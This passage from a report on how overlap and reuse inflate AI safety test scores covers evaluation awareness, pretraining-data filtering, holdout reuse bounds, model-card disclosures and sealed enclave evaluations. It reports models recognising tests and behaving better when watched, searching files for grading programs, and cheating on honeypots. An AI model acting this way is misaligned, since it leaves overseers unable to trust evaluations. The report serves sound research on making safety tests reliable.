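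Training aimed at a test can also improve a model's behaviour outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would raise a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The search covered ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The strongest methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

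This is good evidence that optimising for a test doesn't always make the result narrow. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, so a trick that worked on only one would have helped them less. The findings also describe the strongest methods, so they are weaker evidence of what a developer should expect from an average one. In both studies, the researchers could tell whether the improvement was general only because they had kept some tests out of the process.

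### Recognising a test

A model trained on test-like scenarios may also learn to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently during them.

Memorising the jam factory test helps a model only on that test and close copies of it, but a model that has learned to recognise tests can also recognise one with a plot it has never seen, because it responds to signs such as placeholder names or an improbably convenient secret. Removing near-duplicates doesn't prevent this, and a held-out set of new honeypots won't reveal it if they show the same signs.

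A model can both remember particular tasks and use strategies that work across many tasks. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that often says it remembers tasks it has seen before and regularly searches its files for the program that will grade its work. Its statements could reflect memory of particular tasks, though a model's claim to remember something is weak evidence that it does. Searching for the grading program works on any task that has one.

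A developer can separate the effects of memory and test recognition by changing one thing at a time. It can give the jam factory scenario a new plot but keep the artificial style, which removes any benefit from memory. Separately, it can keep the original plot but replace the placeholder names and tidy emails with realistic ones, which makes the test harder to recognise. If misbehaviour rises only after the second change, the model's good behaviour on the original test more likely came from recognition than from memory.

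#### Does safety training teach recognition?

In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims covertly. They evaluated the models on scenarios chosen to differ from the training ones. This guards against the narrow habits described above, but it gives less protection against models recognising that they are being tested, since two very different scenarios can both be obviously artificial.

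The method first selects examples of good behaviour for the model to learn from. The researchers discarded every example in which the model showed awareness of being tested, according to the speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, who worked on the study. Awareness still rose during a very small training run. The speaker expects any developer that trains modern models with reinforcement learning to see the same effect.

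The filter could remove only what the model had written about being tested. The scenarios themselves remained, so the model could still learn to associate their style with a certain kind of behaviour. In that case, overlap would have caused the rise. But reinforcement learning could also encourage a model to work out how it will be graded on any task, including mathematics, and the result isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

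OpenAI calls this wider tendency metagaming. A model is metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation, whether or not it believes it is in a test. Evaluation awareness in the narrower sense concerns whether a model acts better because it knows someone is testing its alignment. Removing the signs of a test would help with the narrower problem, but a model might also reason about monitors in ordinary use.

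#### Effects on behaviour

A model can notice a test and still behave as it normally would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how much knowing about a test changes behaviour. The experiment used a honeypot that tempts models to cheat on a task, with one line added to inform the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

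Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across all of peralice's honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark that wasn't designed as a trap. This pattern fits a model that behaves well mainly when it recognises a honeypot. The evidence is thin, since peralice tested the added line on one environment and the ordinary benchmark on one task, and calls the work tentative. The results also don't show whether Anthropic's safety training or something else taught the model to recognise traps.

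Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction when they compared OpenAI's tests of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

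They then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was a test had no significant effect. Telling them the test's real objective raised scores substantially, and telling them a false one lowered scores. This may explain part of the contrast with Fable 5.2, because the line peralice added mentioned "agent behaviour" and so also hinted at the objective.

The result also suggests how overlap could inflate scores on a behaviour test even if the model has not memorised any answers. A model trained on thousands of honeypots has had many chances to learn what honeypots measure. If it then guesses the objective correctly, its test score should rise, as it did when Hsu and Arnesen named the objective, but its behaviour in real use might not change at all. Nobody has yet shown all these steps in one experiment, but a developer could check for the effect by measuring the gap between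 the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, before and after safety training.

Developers should measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, not just how often the model recognises one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema points out that the report barely estimates whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

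Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, all of them outside that 43%. If awareness never affected whether the model misbehaved, the rate without awareness would still be 2%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in every one of the 43%, the rate without it would be 45%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the count alone can't narrow the range.

OpenAI also treats the problem as a limit on its tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, meaning whether test results hold outside the test. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits that search for misbehaviour. According to a press summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when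 they are being tested.

### Filtering descriptions of tests from pretraining data

Models can also learn about tests by reading about them. Researchers publish their scenarios, scoring rules and monitoring methods, and this text ends up in the pretraining data that developers collect from the web. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that developers of potentially dangerous models remove information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods from pretraining data. Cam argues that this is technically feasible, would make metagaming less useful and could help developers catch alignment failures in the short term.

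Cam is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful, but says the reasons depend heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Cam therefore wants more experiments before making formal recommendations. Geodesic, the research group where Cam works on the question, is running some.

*The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposed a broader version of this idea earlier. It suggests that the crudest form of the filter could drop whole forums about alignment and most machine-learning papers, and argues that this could bring large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability. Cam's version targets specific tests and oversight methods, so it should keep much more of the useful material.

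One objection is that a filter will miss some descriptions. The methods for finding near-duplicates had trouble with paraphrases even when given the exact test item to look for, and this filter would have to recognise any discussion of a test. Filtering can still help, since a model that has read one vague summary probably knows less than one that has read the full scenario 50 times. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on a related worry about publishing risks, notes that one experiment needed huge amounts of training text to produce its main effects. If the same is true of test descriptions, an imperfect filter might be good enough, but the unfiltered text might also have mattered less.

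That post also warns that secrecy would cut outside researchers off from useful work. Filtering mostly avoids this problem because people can still read the text. But it creates another problem for developers that use their strongest models for safety research, because a model that knows little about evaluations will be less help in designing them. A developer could add the material back for a separate research model, though that model would be harder to test.

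The most serious objection to filtering pretraining data is that models have other ways to recognise a test. Filtering wouldn't stop a model from noticing that a fake email server gives inconsistent replies, or from looking up a benchmark online. It also wouldn't stop the developer's safety training from teaching the model what honeypots look like, which the Apollo Research and OpenAI study suggests may happen. A filter would therefore work best for a developer that had already stopped training on scenarios like its tests.

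An experiment could train two copies of a model, one with the descriptions and one without, and compare how much each changes its behaviour between tests and realistic use. The test scenarios would have to be new. If they were already published, the filter that removes the descriptions would also remove the scenarios, and any difference between the copies could arise because one had memorised the scenarios, not because it was better at recognising tests.

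## Keeping test prompts away from those who train the model

A test can lose its independence from training even if nobody copies its prompts into the training data. Suppose the developer of the jam chatbot has 400 test prompts that appear nowhere in the training data. Its engineers run the test after every training run, keep the changes that raised the block rate and drop the others. Because their choices depend on the test prompts, the final model does slightly better on those 400 prompts than on new ones from the same source.

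A safety test becomes slightly less reliable each time its results guide a decision about the model. A search for near-duplicates can't detect this, because it doesn't put matching text in the training data, and splitting the data by source doesn't prevent it. The developer has to limit who sees the prompts and how much the training team learns from the results.

### Choosing the best of many versions

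The simplest way to make a test less useful is to run many versions of a model on it and publish the best score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a leading AI company that privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer.

Suppose a developer does the same with a 400-prompt safety test, and all 27 versions would block exactly 80% of new prompts. Chance gives each measured block rate a standard deviation of

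√(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02

or two percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best version scores about 84%. On a fresh test it would fall back to about 80%.

The effect is usually smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts. If the versions' scores have correlation r, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 it halves, and the best version scores about 82%.

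Real versions also differ in quality. If their true block rates have a standard deviation of two points, and chance adds measurement error with the same standard deviation, the version with the highest score has an average measured block rate of about 85.7% and an average true rate of about 82.8%. The developer is right to choose that version, but needs to test it on other prompts to estimate its true block rate.

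Test scores become more inflated when a developer makes decisions that build on one another. Suppose 101 guards label 1,000 test prompts by tossing a coin. The best guard will get about 54% right. Now suppose the developer learns only whether each guard scored above or below 50%, reverses the labels of those below, and combines all 101 by majority vote. The combined guard will get about 60% of the test prompts right, but only 50% of new ones.

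*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar result from statistics, known as Freedman's paradox. An analyst picks out the variables that seem to predict an outcome, then fits a regression to them using the same data. The regression shows statistically significant relationships even when none exist.

### How much a result gives away

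Dwork and colleagues show that the damage depends on how much information the results carry. Suppose that for any model chosen without looking at the test, the score is misleading with a probability of at most β. If the developer has received k bits of feedback from the test, there are at most 2^k different messages it could have received, and so at most 2^k different models it could have gone on to build. The chance that the test misleads on at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances. The final score is therefore reliable with a probability of at least

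1 − 2^k · β

For a block rate measured on n independent prompts, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a value for β. The chance that the score overstates the true rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting 2^k · e^(−2nε²) equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √((k · ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n))

With 95% probability, the final score is too high by no more than this margin. The table applies the formula to a test of 1,000 prompts.

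| Feedback before the final test | Bits | Largest overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 |
| 10 pass-or-fail results | 10 | 7.0 |
| One exact score | About 10 | 7.0 |
| 50 pass-or-fail results | 50 | 13.7 |
| 10 exact scores | About 100 | 19.0 |

An exact score on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so it carries as much information as about ten pass-or-fail results. A developer that wants to keep using a test should therefore give its training team only pass-or-fail results.

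These are worst-case limits, and a team that makes sensible changes will usually stay well below them. But the actual overstatement can reach about half the limit. The coin-tossing guards revealed 101 bits, for which the limit is about 19 points, and the actual overstatement was 10. The limits are too low for a test with repetitive prompts. If the 1,000 prompts use only 50 templates, the safe value of n is 50, and the limit after ten bits rises from 7 points to about 32.

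#### Making a test last longer

Feedback carries less information if it is nearly always the same. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a method that answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy is above a certain level. Suppose a developer plans 50 release checks and agrees to replace the test after a third failure. Only 1,276 sequences of results contain two failures or fewer, so the sequence carries about 10.3 bits instead of 50. The limit is then 7.1 points, about the same as after ten ordinary pass-or-fail results.

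Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a model's results on the training set and on the held-out set. If the two are close, the developer receives only a one-bit confirmation. If they differ, the developer receives a figure with random noise added. The number of questions this method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, mentions a related method by Blum and Hardt for keeping competition leaderboards accurate.

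Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from one source. Red-team prompts rarely meet this assumption, because they come in families of similar prompts and the attacks change over time. Even if they did meet it, the guarantee would cover only new prompts from that source.

Written feedback is harder to control than scores. A paragraph of 500 characters takes up 4,000 bits as plain text, which is enough to make the formula useless for a 1,000-prompt test. Most of those bits carry no information about individual prompts, so the real leak is much smaller. But an engineer who reads even a short comment, such as "it fails when the user pretends to be a cook", knows exactly what training data to write.

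### What developers disclose

Developers publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model and report its test results. These cards vary in how much detail they include about who can access the test prompts.

#### Google

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google ran development evaluations throughout training to monitor the model's progress. People outside the model development team ran separate "assurance evaluations", which informed the decision to release the model. The model team received high-level findings from these, but Google withheld the prompts "to prevent overfitting".

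This arrangement prevents engineers from training on the prompts and limits how much repeated use weakens the test. Repeated use still weakens it somewhat because the findings go back to the team. How quickly this happens depends on how detailed the findings are and how many models Google tests before replacing the prompts, and the card doesn't include either detail.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's violation rate on the automated development test for text was 8.7 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but on the assurance evaluations Google found "similar safety performance" for content policies. If repeated use had made the development tests unreliable, the opposite pattern would be more likely, with good results on the familiar test and worse ones on the held-out prompts. Google also reviewed the losses manually and found that they were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. It published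 no figures for the assurance evaluations, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

Google had already mentioned these evaluations in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no published model card. A company spokesperson said then that the model had gone through both development and assurance evaluations before release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) no longer lists assurance evaluations or includes the statement that Google holds out the test prompts. It does list ethics and safety reviews before release and manual red teaming by specialists outside the model development team, whose high-level findings go back to that team.

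Google may still keep some test prompts from the training team. The Gemini 3 Pro card describes its list of evaluations as incomplete, and Google may have renamed the held-out tests or moved them into the reviews. A fixed held-out set is also less necessary when red-teamers write new attacks for each model. But a reader of the card can't tell whether any of the prompts behind its results were new to the training team.

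Later cards often refer back to earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach, so it has the same gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card and again reports that red-teaming findings go back to the model team.

For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind published a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover the topics they are meant to block, on how well they withstand jailbreaks, and on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. External testers can supply prompts that the training team has never seen, if they keep those prompts private.

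Google also says it updates the prompts in its automated tests, and warns that results are therefore not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. New prompts help keep a test from becoming less informative through reuse, but they make it harder to tell whether a new model is safer than an old one. Google partly solves this by running the new test on both models and reporting the difference.

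#### xAI

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports near-perfect results on internal tests. The refusal test has several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and the model's violation rate was 0.00. With jailbreak templates added to the user's message, the rate was 0.01 for the ordinary version and 0.02 for a version that runs several agents together.

xAI trained Grok 4.20 on examples that reason about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests. The training data included synthetic prompts and real user traffic, and xAI had the model itself apply various attacks to the prompts. The card doesn't state whether xAI kept the test requests or the jailbreak templates out of this data.

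xAI reused the refusal test from its *Grok 4 Model Card*, published nearly eight months earlier, in August 2025. xAI also says it evaluated the model's safety throughout training. If those evaluations included the refusal test, the results could have guided many decisions before the final score.

Other tests in the same card gave much worse results:

| Test of Grok 4.20 | Rate of harmful behaviour |
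|---|---|
| Internal refusal test | 0.00 |
| Internal refusal test with jailbreaks in the user's message | 0.01 |
| Automated audit, cooperation with misuse in chat | 0.14 |
| The same audit, with the model acting as an agent | 0.18 |
| AgentHarm, a public test of harmful tasks for agents | 0.30 |
| AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection | 0.33 |

Overlap with the internal tests could contribute to this difference, but another plausible explanation is that the other tests may be harder than refusing a direct request. The refusal test consists of single requests that clearly violate xAI's policy. AgentHarm uses tasks that require tools, AgentDojo hides instructions in material the model reads, and the audit uses detailed scenarios to pressure the model. A matched set of new requests would help xAI separate these explanations.

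A violation rate of 0.00 is also a sign that the test has little left to measure. On a set of 3,000 prompts, a rate rounded to 0.00 could mean anything from 0 to 14 violations. The audit is more informative here because it distinguishes Grok 4.20 (0.14 in chat) from Grok 4.1 (0.33) and Grok 4 (0.19).

xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model, including for red teaming. Their prompts may well have been new to xAI, but their results don't necessarily apply to the released version, especially if xAI used the findings to improve it.

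#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections on challenging prompts with disallowed content, on jailbreaks and on prompt injection. Readers need to know which model a set of "challenging" prompts was challenging for. If a developer selects prompts that its earlier models failed, the set will be harder than ordinary traffic, but its engineers will also have the most reason to train on those prompts.

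OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text under whatever written policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes tests of the model on internal and external sets. In the internal test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and checked whether the model classified each text correctly under all of them. Either the texts or the policies in such a test can overlap with the training data. A guard might handle new texts well under policies it has trained on, then do badly under a policy that a customer writes. To judge the score, an outsider would need to know whether the texts and the policies were new to the model.

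Anthropic called its Claude 2 test prompts "held-out", which could mean only that no test prompt was in the training data, or also that different people wrote the two sets and nobody used the results to choose between versions. Kutasov and colleagues were much more specific about Anthropic's behaviour tests, naming the released models trained on synthetic honeypots. Readers therefore know to treat those models' low blackmail rates with more caution.

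Ai2's disclosure for Tülu 3 is even better for prompts, because it gives the matching rule and the percentage of each safety test that matched each training dataset. Ai2 publishes its training data anyway, so it gave up little by disclosing this. A commercial developer could publish such percentages without releasing the prompts.

### Sealed outside tests

An outside organisation can write its own prompts and keep them secret from the developer. This is straightforward for an open model, because the organisation can download it and run the test on its own computers. For a closed model, the organisation normally has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. The developer can promise not to store them, but the organisation has to trust it to keep that promise and to keep any logs out of its training data.

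The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers spend heavily to produce weights and rarely let them leave the company. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

#### Google's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google announced in August 2026. The evaluators could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see the prompts.

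The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. The chip also produces a signed hash, a short code calculated from the software it is running. If anyone changes the software, the hash changes, so both sides can check that the enclave runs the program they agreed to.

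Trask and colleagues describe seven steps, which the two sides carry out with PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request the signed hash and check it.
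4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their real material. They can black out secret parts of their code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. A separate tool checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
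7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used this system to test the model on prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark described earlier. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used the system with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

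The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, so earlier use had not weakened them as a test (k = 0 in the notation of Dwork and colleagues). MLCommons had the data providers sign strict non-disclosure terms and did not share the prompts widely, even within its own working groups.

Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure is practical but doesn't show how safe Gemini is. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. The main obstacle is the human effort of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

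#### Where the protection was incomplete

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the tool could not check all the hidden parts against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source.

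The evaluators also had to trust Google in three roles, because it owned the model, provided the cloud, and ran the service that verified the signed hash. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them, but here the cloud company had a stake in the result. There is no sign that Google abused this position, and the arrangement was still much stronger than a promise not to keep logs. Using a cloud company with no stake in the result would make it stronger.

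Two further gaps would remain even if the enclave worked perfectly. None of the seven steps checks that the uploaded weights are those of the model the public uses. The test also covers only the safeguards inside the enclave, so a developer that screens real traffic with a separate guard model has to upload that model too, or the result won't apply to the whole product.

#### Private items from public competitions

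Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, keeps its benchmark items private "so they stay out of training data", according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company collects attacks through public red-teaming competitions, in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. It has run 19 of these competitions since September 2024.

The competitions bring in attackers whom no single developer chose and who can adapt when an attack fails, so their attacks are less likely to reflect the habits of one company's red team. The results also allow more comparison than xAI's scores of zero. On the test of jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. In the November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant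 model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

But the people who wrote the attacks still know them. A competitor can reuse a successful template elsewhere, publish it, or sell the same skills to a developer's red team. Gray Swan also publishes its results for each model, and has tested 54 models on the chemical weapons benchmark. A developer that releases ten models gets ten scores, and can learn something from each about what kind of training helps. By the formula above, this feedback could matter a great deal in the worst case, though a test used for a handful of releases a year has far fewer chances to lose validity through reuse than an internal test that engineers run every day.

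### What secrecy cannot prevent

Hiding the test prompts prevents the developer from copying them, and limiting feedback on the results keeps the test useful for longer. But the developer's own data can still resemble the hidden prompts. If the developer collects jailbreaks from the same websites as the evaluator, or hires the same firm to write prompts, its data can contain near-duplicates of test prompts it has never seen.

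| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Google's assurance evaluations | The training team copying the prompts | Feedback from repeated findings, and shared habits within one company |
| Private items sent to a developer's servers | Anyone finding the prompts on the web | The developer's logs, published scores and similar public attacks |
| Reserve prompts in a secure enclave | Copying from logs, and wear before the first use | Training data from similar sources or writers |

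AILuminate is especially vulnerable to this problem because its practice and official sets come from the same pool of prompts. If training on the practice prompts raises scores on the hidden ones, as happened with the two halves of the murder-mystery test, the block rate measured in an enclave would be inflated even if the enclave worked correctly.

Evaluators can reduce the resemblance between test prompts and training data by using several unrelated groups of writers, and they can check whether the block rate varies between groups. They can also have some prompts written after the developer has finished training, though the writers may still use old templates. Neither precaution helps if the model detects that it is being tested.

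#### The price of keeping prompts hidden

A reasonable objection to sealed tests is that outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Readers of Young's study could see that one supposed attack was a request for a late refund, and could discount the result. In a sealed test, the same mistake would make the guard look weak. A developer with a poor score might suspect bad labels but could not prove it.

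The evaluator can answer much of this objection by publishing a random sample of prompts after each round, letting others check the labels, and replacing the published prompts with new ones from a reserve. The sample has to be random because an evaluator that chose which prompts to publish could leave out the embarrassing ones. Writing the replacements costs money, but the test would not be worth much if nobody could check it.

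A similar arrangement can deal with the complaint that secrecy leaves dangerous flaws unrepaired. If AVERI finds that a model gives out instructions for a weapon, the developer needs to know the details quickly. AVERI could hand over the failed prompts and retire them from the sealed test, along with any that use the same templates. The developer could then use them for training and to test whether the repair holds.

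### What an outsider would need to know

Public commitments on transparency have focused on results. According to Fortune, Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes. A developer could keep these promises without saying whether its test prompts resembled its training data.

To judge the overlap, an outsider would need the following facts about each safety test:

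- **Where the prompts came from.** This means the people, generators, public datasets and user traffic behind the test, and which of them also supplied training data.
- **How the developer divided the data.** The developer should say whether it split the prompts at random or by source.
- **How it searched for matches.** The developer should name the method and threshold, and say whether it compared templates and requests separately.
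- **What share of the test matched.** The share of training data removed is a poor substitute, as Tülu 3's figures showed.
- **The block rate on matching and non-matching prompts.** The developer should give the number of prompts and templates in each group, along with the false alarm rate on harmless prompts of the same style.
- **How often it has used the test.** This includes the number of versions tested, the date of the first use, and whether any result influenced a training decision or the choice of version to release.
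- **Who saw what.** Engineers who receive a pass or fail learn much less than engineers who read the failed prompts.
- **Which system it tested.** The developer should say whether this was the released version and which guard models were running.

If a developer can't provide everything, the most valuable items are the share of test prompts that matched training data and the separate block rates for matched and unmatched prompts. An outsider can use the share alone to calculate a lower limit on the block rate for new attacks. The separate rates measure that block rate directly, at least for the kinds of overlap the search can find. For an old internal test like xAI's, the record of past use is just as important.

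None of this requires the developer to publish attack prompts. Some of the information is commercially sensitive, such as the names of the firms that supply training data. A developer could show those details to an auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

Checking for overlap is harder for outside evaluators, because the developer has the training data and they have the hidden prompts. A secure enclave could compare the two. The developer would upload its safety training data, the evaluator would upload its sealed test, and a program that both had approved would search for near-duplicates and release only the share of test prompts that matched. Comparing 50,000 training prompts with 12,000 test prompts takes little computation compared to running a large model. Google's pilot used the enclave to test a model, not to compare training data, but the seven steps would be much the same.
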